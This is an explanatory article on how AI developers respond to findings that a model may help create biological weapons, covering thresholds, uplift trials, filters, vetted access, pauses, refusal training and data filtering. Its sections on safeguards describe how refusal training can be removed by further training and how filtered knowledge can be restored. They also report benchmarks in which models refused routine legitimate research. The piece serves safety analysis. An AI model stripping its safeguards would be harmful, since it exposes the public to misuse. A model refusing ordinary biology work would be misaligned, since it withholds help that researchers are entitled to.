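# What to do when an AI model is found to pose serious biological risk: refining the model, restricting access and pausing development

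## What counts as a finding of biological risk, and which responses exist

AI developers use the term biological risk for the chance that someone will use one of their models to help make or release a biological weapon. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learned biology along with the other subjects in their training text. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models for this risk and have published policies that tie their next steps to the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind the company's first policy, from September 2023, as an if-then commitment to apply stricter protections if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

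A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set by the developer in advance, at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder, whether inside the model, around it or in the rules about who may use it. Most of the company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contain such thresholds.

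### Uplift and dual use

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In a harmless hypothetical example, a hundred people who have never repaired a bicycle try to fix a broken gear with a manual and a search engine, and thirty succeed. Another hundred beginners have the same resources plus a chatbot, and fifty succeed. The uplift is twenty percentage points. If only thirty people in the second group had succeeded, the uplift would be zero, however well the chatbot did in a quiz about bicycles.

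The comparison group matters a great deal, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. A tester who finds little difference between a new model and last year's free chatbot therefore cannot conclude that the new model is below any of these companies' thresholds.

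Dual-use means useful for both beneficial and harmful work, so a request alone does not show which the person intends. A locksmith, a tenant who has lost her keys and a burglar can all ask, in the same words, how to open a door without a key. Biology has many such questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the large developers belong, points out in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that the knowledge that lets a model assist with vaccine development could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Responses to biological risk therefore also hinder beneficial work, because a developer cannot block the questions attackers ask without blocking legitimate users who ask the same ones.

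### From a test score to a finding

Developers rely on four main kinds of test. Knowledge questions test the model on written biology problems. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, as an attacker might, and judge how useful its help would be. Uplift trials are controlled trials that compare how far volunteers get with and without the model. In agent tasks, testers give the model software tools and a multi-step job, such as a computational biology problem, and record how much of it the model completes. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model, covers uplift trials, red-teaming, knowledge questions and short computational tasks.

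Of these, only the controlled trial measures uplift directly. The others are proxies, which are better at ruling out a risk than at establishing one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. The company also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Its final determination is a judgement based on all the evidence, including expert opinion and outside tests. Anthropic's most demanding verdicts seem to rely even more on people. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, most of the company's case that this model could not replace top weapons expertise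 came from red-teaming by experts and non-experts.

A finding of biological risk is a developer's judgement that a model has reached a threshold, or that nobody can rule this out. The table lists the three companies' thresholds. CB-1 is Anthropic's chemical and biological threshold for non-novel weapons, and CB-2 is its threshold for novel ones.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | What the company then does |
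|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tightens security during development; puts strong misuse safeguards in place before outside release |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or no one, because the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or run the full production cycle without people | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
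| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a non-novel weapon with catastrophic potential | Keeps its "ASL-3" protections or better |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use; advises policymakers on early detection |
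| Google: tracked capability level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks with significant but not severe harm | Assesses the remaining risk before outside release |
| Google: alert threshold | The same actors | Nothing yet: the model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment | Analyses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| Google: critical capability level | The same actors | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Adds a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and stronger protection of the model's parameters |

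OpenAI and Anthropic both set a lower threshold for models that help novices with known agents and an upper one for models that help skilled people with new agents. More capable novices would mean more frequent attacks with weapons the world has some experience of. According to OpenAI, a novel agent could kill millions, with few defences available. At its upper threshold, CB-2, Anthropic worries about events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Google classifies risk by the attacker's resources and the scale of harm, and has no separate category for novel agents.

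The safeguards a developer needs depend on who might misuse the model. Safeguards against novices have to discourage people with little skill or patience, while at CB-2 a developer would have to stop a team with millions of dollars, whose questions may look just like those of a legitimate laboratory. Anthropic recommends that at this level even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to bypass a model's safeguards reliably or to steal the model. It offers this as a standard for the whole industry and declines to commit to meeting it alone.

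The term "ASL-3" comes from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic no longer organizes the policy mainly around these levels, but it still uses "ASL-3" as the name for a set of protections: automated filters, exemptions from them for trusted users, continual testing for weaknesses, and security against theft. It first released a model under this standard in 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists these protections among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

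None of these definitions is exact enough to settle a case by itself. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's commentary, points out that the High threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. This is a serious gap for anyone who has to act on a trial result, because a trial measures that percentage. The scale of harm also differs between OpenAI's own documents. Its Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its governance framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

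Definitions also change. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold, saying it wanted to track the danger better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy. In it, according to The Next Web, the company concluded that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but still do not meet the new definition. The new wording may well describe the danger more precisely, but it also means that evidence which would plausibly have counted as a finding in April did not count as one in August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness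 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so its thresholds may change as well.

Companies often add protections before it is clear that a model has crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic judged to have met CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic still introduced protections against the dangers covered by both thresholds. The post proposes formal warning levels between the two, based on which bottlenecks a model removes for an attacker. Google's alert thresholds, set below its critical level, already serve a similar purpose, though Google may raise one if it decides that the model is still far from dangerous. Anthropic sometimes applies protections without first establishing that a model has met a threshold. Its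 Transparency Hub records that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was released with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

### The responses, from least to most restrictive

A developer with a finding in hand has five broad responses.

1. Refine the model. Model refinement acts on the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, so that the model knows less about dangerous subjects or refuses more requests.
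2. Filter its answers. A safety classifier, a separate automated system, acts on the traffic: it reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous.
3. Limit its users. Vetted access acts on the audience. The developer withholds some capabilities from the public and gives them to people whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked.
4. Hold back or withdraw the release. This acts on the product, which outsiders cannot use at all or can no longer use.
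5. Pause development. A development pause acts on the models that do not exist yet: the developer stops further training or scaling until it has met stated conditions.

The idea of a graded scale is older than the current policies. In 2022 Toby Shevlane argued for "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model through an interface it controls instead of giving them the model itself. In 2023 Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out a range of "deployment corrections" for a model found to be dangerous after release, from restricting particular users to shutting the model down.

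The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy covers the lower part of the scale in much more detail, sorting safeguards by function into five groups. Capability limitation removes dangerous knowledge, for instance by leaving texts out of the training data. Behavioural alignment trains the model to decline requests. Both are forms of refinement, but a model that has learned to refuse still contains the knowledge. Detection and intervention covers filters and the monitoring of accounts over time. Access control covers identity checks and staged release to growing groups of users. The last group, ecosystem mitigations, is mostly outside the developer's control. It includes the screening of orders and customers by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which a developer can support by sharing what it learns about attempted misuse. The taxonomy also sorts safeguards by whether they apply to the model, the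 system around it, or society.

The forum marked how established each technique was in July 2025. All its member firms included refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers in their safety frameworks, but only some included data filtering. The forum classed user verification as experimental or only proposed, yet a year later Anthropic listed access controls for trusted users among its standing protections. The forum's taxonomy has no entry for withdrawing a model or pausing development. Those responses come from the companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's rule for Critical, and from Anthropic's statement, added in April 2026, that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

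The five responses are ordered roughly by how much each takes away from ordinary users, which can be a poor guide to the burden it imposes. A clumsy filter that blocks most of virology may hurt a vaccine researcher more than a vetting scheme that gives her the full model after a week of paperwork. Users would hardly notice that dangerous texts had been left out of the training data, but a developer who discovers the problem in a finished model would have to retrain it.

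A developer can combine several responses. Anthropic planned its ASL-3 deployment safeguards in October 2024 as four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone gets around the other three. The forum's main argument for layers is that they should fail independently. Suppose that refusal training misses one dangerous request in ten, and a filter also misses one in ten. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, one request in a hundred gets through both. If the same requests defeat both, one in ten still gets through. The number of safeguards is therefore a poor guide to the protection they give together.

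Some responses also depend on others. An exemption for vetted users, for example, requires a filter to exempt them from. Others can conflict. The forum notes that outright refusals may lead attackers to vary their approach and make misuse harder to detect, so a developer might in some cases monitor requests it would otherwise refuse.

Which of the five responses a developer can use depends on who holds the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a partner's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Its developer can use all five responses, and can add or tighten most of them after release. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and run it without the developer's filter or user checks. Google warns that releasing the parameters may also allow people to remove safeguards trained into the model. The forum also considers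 refusal training less robust in open-weight models, and in hosted models that customers may train further through an API. The developer of an open-weight model is therefore left with refining it before release and deciding whether to release it at all, because withdrawing the official copy does not affect the copies people already have. The same is true of a hosted model whose parameters are stolen, so all three companies pair their misuse safeguards with security for the parameters.

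Other developers' models limit what any single company can achieve. The forum expects that as training gets cheaper, others will reach the same level of ability, possibly without safeguards, and it gives this as a reason to strengthen checks outside AI, such as those on DNA orders. When Google decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable, it may take into account whether a comparable model with weaker protections is already public. Google argues that one more release then adds little risk. This is probably right, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

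## Reading the finding before choosing a response

A developer that finds its model may help someone make a biological weapon needs to know more before choosing a response. The choice depends on whom the model helps, which step of the work it helps with, whether anyone can separate the dangerous ability from ordinary biology, whether the model is hosted or open-weight, and how firm the evidence is. Two models with the same score on the same test can therefore need quite different responses.

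### Whom the model helps

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of actor. A person working alone mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still lacks practical skill. An organized group can pool its skills and facilities, so it can do more with the same information. Insiders, who already work in a laboratory, can get around checks on identity and purpose, which makes a model's safeguards less effective against them. State programmes probably gain least in relative terms because they already employ specialists, but even a small improvement could matter a great deal to a team with advanced laboratories.

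Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a similar view from seven invited experts, who each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks. They expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most. An undergraduate would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement, and the model gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. A trial that recruits only novices may therefore miss the people who gain most.

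A filter on the public app offers little protection if the worry is a state programme. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated, determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its parameters. The company did not think states were making this a priority. The useful measures against such a state are securing the parameters and, in the extreme case, not building the model in the first place.

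### At which step it helps

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, describes developing a biological weapon as long, skilled work that is prone to failure and often has one or more bottlenecks. The value of a model's help depends heavily on whether it removes a bottleneck.

In a hypothetical project with five independent steps, a beginner has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 5% chance at the last. The chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3.3%. A tool that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to 3.6%, while a tool that gives the beginner a 50% chance at the hard step raises it to 33%. The average score across the five steps would rise by two percentage points with the first tool and nine with the second, which badly understates how much more the second tool improves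 the chance of finishing.

A decision-maker should therefore ask for separate results for each step. Chan and colleagues want evaluations to measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. If the model provides knowledge that users would otherwise lack, refining or filtering it may restore that barrier. If the remaining barrier is physical, the developer may have more time, and checks outside AI, such as those on DNA orders, become more important.

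### Separating the danger from ordinary biology

Some dangerous knowledge has few other uses, so blocking it does little harm to science. Other abilities are used in much of modern biology. In one test, for example, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics to evaluate Mythos 5 on a harmless virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The model received 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's protein shell and had to estimate the probability that each would assemble. It could submit its answers only once. Anthropic compared its results with those of a specialized model trained on protein sequences.

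Mythos 5 had the highest median score of any model tested in all five versions of the test. In some versions, Anthropic supplied potentially misleading extra data from a different type of the virus. Several earlier Claude models did worse with this data, while Mythos 5 scored about the same, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. The result is less alarming than it may sound, because every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten the specialized model and there was no human comparison group. Anthropic itself calls success on this test "necessary but insufficient" for designing new shells.

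A gene therapy researcher needs this ability, and nothing obvious distinguishes her request from a malicious one. Two of Anthropic's launches show how much this matters. In 2025, when the concern was people with basic training, Anthropic aimed its filter at a narrow range of harmful information. In 2026, when the concern had grown to include skilled teams, Anthropic restricted frontier biology research on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and began setting up access to the withheld abilities for vetted users.

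A developer can get a rough idea of which response fits by sorting a sample of real requests into three groups: prohibited, clearly harmless, and legitimate but similar to prohibited ones. If the last group is small, a filter or further training may be enough. If it includes much of biologists' daily work, the developer must either block many legitimate requests or find out who is making them.

### Hosted or open-weight

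Whether a model is hosted or open-weight affects how to interpret a test result as well as how to respond to it. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and uplift trials on a version of Mythos 5 whose refusal safeguards it had removed. For a hosted model, such a result shows what someone could do after getting past every protection or stealing the parameters. For an open-weight model, the result is closer to what any determined user could do, and may still be an underestimate because users can train the model further on specialist data.

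The same inconclusive evidence should count more heavily against publishing a model's parameters than against a hosted launch, because developers can change the safeguards after release only if the model is hosted.

Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialized biological tools in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. A general-purpose model may be able to operate such tools, so testing the model alone can miss part of what a user could do with it.

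### How firm the evidence is

The word "uplift" is used for very different studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description of the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. Describing the two most relevant trials of 2026 this way resolves much of the apparent conflict between them.

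*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on practical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received no protocols and had to choose their own materials. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks that simulates part of a virology workflow.

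Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce that difference. But the group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

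Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. They had not planned this analysis before seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than the main result. The main result is also weak, because fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, which was about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

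Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On a test of practical virology knowledge, they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for those with only the internet and 22.2% for experts without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

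The headline figure from the study by Zhang and colleagues, 4.16, is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the earlier bicycle example, where 50 beginners in a hundred succeeded instead of 30, the success rate was 1.67 times as high but the odds were 2.33 times as high. Accuracy in the study rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. The 1.42 from the laboratory trial is a ratio of success rates, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.16.

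Even if the two results were in the same unit, they would measure different things. A participant at a computer can copy a model's answer into a form, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. In a laboratory, the participant still has to carry out the instructions by hand. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Some of the gain at the computer may also come from help in finding the right source. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper for one set of problems, and on that set those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that set, so this result is only suggestive.

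The viral shell test is even further removed from laboratory work, because no human user took part. A model can predict biological properties very well, help a novice answer written questions, and still barely help the same novice finish an experiment. Both trials also used models from around mid-2025, about a year older than Mythos 5, so a weak result in the laboratory trial is poor evidence that Mythos 5 is safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case, since better models, better tools and more practised users could increase the effect.

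*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by a team mostly at Amazon. More than 500 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. In biology, they judged 19% of the model-assisted work to reflect expert-level instruction, yet the model did not make the plans materially better than those written with a search engine. Good instructions therefore do not prove uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study does not show what would happen in a laboratory.

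On current evidence, mid-2025 models gave novices a large advantage on written and computational problems and probably a small one in practical work. Chan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, but they also cite an analysis that disputes it on the grounds that researchers overstate how much the need for practical skill protects against misuse.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI made their first decisions before results from any of these trials were available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Opus 4, was comfortably below the threshold, but it had improved on some of the proxy tests. Anthropic then decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not they turned out to be necessary. It wanted the protections ready in time, and it expected to improve them through use.

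Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several proxy tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so in May 2025 it released Opus 4 under the higher standard and reserved the right to return to the lower one. It did not apply the higher standard to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, because it judged that Sonnet 4 did not come near the threshold.

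In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The test results were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the model did no better than earlier ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then chose ten hard questions that mainly required a thorough search of the literature. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models were already on the edge of the threshold, and that a series of small improvements can cross it even if no single one looks important. This is a good reason not to compare a model only with the one before it, but it doesn't establish which improvement crossed the threshold.

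One reason to act on a risk that nobody can rule out is that testing takes time. According to Anthropic, determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. Participants in the laboratory trial used Opus 4, among other models, and the results appeared almost nine months after Opus 4's release. A developer that waits for such a trial before acting will usually have released the model, and perhaps its successor, by the time the results appear.

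The other part of the case is that the two possible mistakes differ in size. Suppose an attack would harm society a thousand times as much as the protections that might prevent it. The protections are then worth having if they have more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing such an attack. Adding an unnecessary filter is also reversible, unlike an epidemic.

The objection is that this reasoning can justify almost any restriction, because a large enough harm outweighs any drawback. Restrictions based on weak evidence then hold back useful science. No test can show that a very capable model is harmless, so "cannot rule out" may soon describe every new model. Anthropic's statements suggest that this has happened. In 2025 it presented the higher standard as a precaution that it might withdraw. By June 2026 it wrote that it would place Mythos 5 above the lower of its two thresholds unless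 it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

Much of the dispute is about who has to prove what. Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as material only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing plans. Zhang and colleagues put the burden on developers, who must either show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or adopt much stronger protections. These standards can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. For example, the interval around the laboratory trial's estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial does not establish that the models helped, but it does not rule out a doubling of success either.

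The best reply to the objection is that stronger responses should require stronger evidence. Both companies acted on specific warning signs and still released their models. A suspicion is enough to justify a narrow filter with exemptions for vetted users, because such a filter imposes little burden. A pause in development, or a filter that blocks most advanced biology, needs firmer evidence. This reply works well for Opus 4 but less well for Fable 5, whose restrictions affect much more legitimate research.

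Anthropic's most important evidence for Fable 5 was an exercise in plant biology. Six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. The sample was very small, and every team had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure how much the model helped. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was still short of the upper threshold, mainly because it rarely produced original ideas and judged its own plans poorly, but restricted the public version. That seems defensible given how close to the threshold the company thought the model was, though reasonable people could want evidence from more than six teams before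 limiting a whole area of research.

A developer that takes a precaution also needs a way to decide when to end it. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting the criteria before collecting data, so that nobody can reinterpret an unwelcome result. When their study found material uplift in the radiological scenarios, Amazon retrained the model, updated its filter and repeated the test, and the new version fell below the thresholds. A developer that restricts a model on suspicion could likewise state at the outset which result would lead it to lift the restriction.

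### How over- and under-reaction show themselves

Over-reaction often begins when someone reads a test score as a measure of uplift. The effects appear quickly, as blocked scientists complain, apply for exemptions or move to another company's model. The developer can also measure the problem, as Anthropic does when it uses slower monitoring after the fact to estimate how often its filter stops harmless requests. This estimate will be too low because it leaves out researchers who gave up or never asked.

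Under-reaction often begins when someone reads an inconclusive trial as proof of safety, and it can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a serious attack has a 2% chance in any given year and a new model doubles this to 4%. A year without an attack is then 96% likely with the model and 98% likely without it, so such a year is almost no evidence that the developer did enough. The useful warnings come before an attack. Outside testers may get more out of the model than the developer did, or monitoring may find serious attempts at misuse. Users may also report no difficulty with the safeguards, as nearly 90% of the participants with models did in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

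A developer hears complaints when it over-reacts to a finding, but it usually has to look for evidence that it has under-reacted. If it adjusts its safeguards only in response to feedback, it will tend to loosen them, whatever the real risk. To correct for this, it has to fund the search for evidence of under-reaction itself, by repeating laboratory trials with newer models and including participants who already have some training.

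## Refining the model: removing dangerous knowledge or training it to refuse

Developers have four main ways to refine a model. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, leave dangerous material out of its training data, try to erase the knowledge after training, or confine the knowledge to parts of the network that they can remove. The options available after a bad test result depend on how far training has progressed. In pretraining, a language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same parameters to make the model useful and shape its behaviour. Tests for biological risk usually come near the end of this process, when leaving material out of the data or confining the knowledge would require the developer to start training again.

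| Method | What happens to the parameters | When the developer must choose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | They change so that the model declines certain requests, but the knowledge stays | Any time after pretraining | Refusals of legitimate requests |
| Data filtering | They never store most of the excluded knowledge | Before pretraining | Loss of neighbouring knowledge; a finished model needs complete retraining |
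| Unlearning | They change so that the model can no longer easily use the knowledge | Any time after pretraining | Possible damage to other abilities |
| Removable knowledge | A reserved group of them stores the knowledge, and the developer later sets that group to zero | Before pretraining | About 5–6% more computing power in a small experiment |

### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. This takes far less computing power than pretraining and works on a finished model, so it causes little delay. The result can look impressive. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model released in August 2025, on long written questions about biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer.

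Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can leave its dangerous knowledge in place. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy of one of its models to comply with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. After more training aimed at biology, it scored higher than human experts on the same written questions.

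Anyone who can change a model's parameters can undo its refusal training. Users of a hosted model usually can't, so the training stays in place unless the developer removes it, although determined users sometimes find ways around it.

Refusal training also results in both missed threats and unnecessary refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The models failed to recognize many disguised threats and refused a significant share of routine research tasks. The providers' separate filters caused some of those refusals, but the models still refused a substantial share of the requests that reached them.

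A single refusal rate can hide this problem. If a test contains 50 dangerous requests and 50 harmless ones, a model that refuses only the dangerous requests has the same 50% refusal rate as one that refuses only the harmless requests. *BioTIER* (2026) therefore sorts requests into graded levels of risk, from benign knowledge to catastrophic misuse, and recommends who should have access to each. A developer that measures refusals at each level can tell whether more training is making the model safer or only less useful to biologists.

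### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Data filtering is meant to stop the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough public experiment on this method. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the text, and the others from filtered versions. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in 2026.

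The full filter had two stages. A quick search looked for terms from a list based on specialist biology papers and passed about 92% of documents without further review. A small classifier then screened the rest and removed those it labeled as being about the dangerous topics. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

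The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but this finding does not cover knowledge close to the filtered topics, which a vaccine researcher cares about.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of models protected only by post-training methods. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge.

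In absolute terms, the protection is modest. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs), and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The test questions and texts they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could require scarcer expertise. No one knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

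A more basic limit is that a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well on this version of the test. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web, because the model could find such passages itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, which limits what the model adds. The study of novices by Zhang and colleagues weakly supports this, since models did not help participants who already had the key scientific paper. But a more capable model may be much better at explaining and applying what it reads. The reply also matters less for skilled teams, who already know the literature and want help with design and planning.

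For a hosted model, this limit can be useful, because the developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of the missing knowledge only when a vetted researcher is using it.

### How much filtering is enough, and when

Results from the large companies are less striking. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. On a test of harmful abilities, models trained on the remaining text beat random guessing by 33% less, and they kept their beneficial abilities. For example, if random guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored 40%, the filtered model would score 35%. This reduction is useful, but it would not make a dangerous model safe.

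OpenAI also filtered hazardous material for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology data. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. Reducing the amount of biology data evidently limits a model's knowledge much less than removing a topic does. A model may learn almost as much from five hundred texts on a subject as from a thousand.

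Removing all the dangerous text from a model's training data is difficult because a classifier has to recognize it first. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A stricter setting removes more useful science, while a looser one lets more dangerous text through. A larger model may also learn a good deal from the few dangerous documents that remain.

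*Deep Ignorance* also does not show how well filtering works at the scale of current frontier models. Its models were small, and the researchers stopped training them once the models scored 50% on a public four-option multiple-choice test. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it still knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the effect.

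The other obstacle is that the data has to be filtered before pretraining. If the developer plans for this, the filter adds less than 1% to the computing cost. If it discovers the problem in a finished model, it has to pay for pretraining again and wait for the new model. In practice, a bad test result usually leads the developer to filter the data for the next model and protect the current one by other means.

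### Unlearning after training

In 2024 unlearning seemed to offer a way around this delay. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called RMU, along with WMDP, a set of test questions that O'Brien and colleagues later used. RMU trains a finished model further so that its internal representation of dangerous text becomes useless, while its handling of other text stays roughly the same. Circuit breaking, another method from that year, redirects the model's internal activity when the model processes dangerous material.

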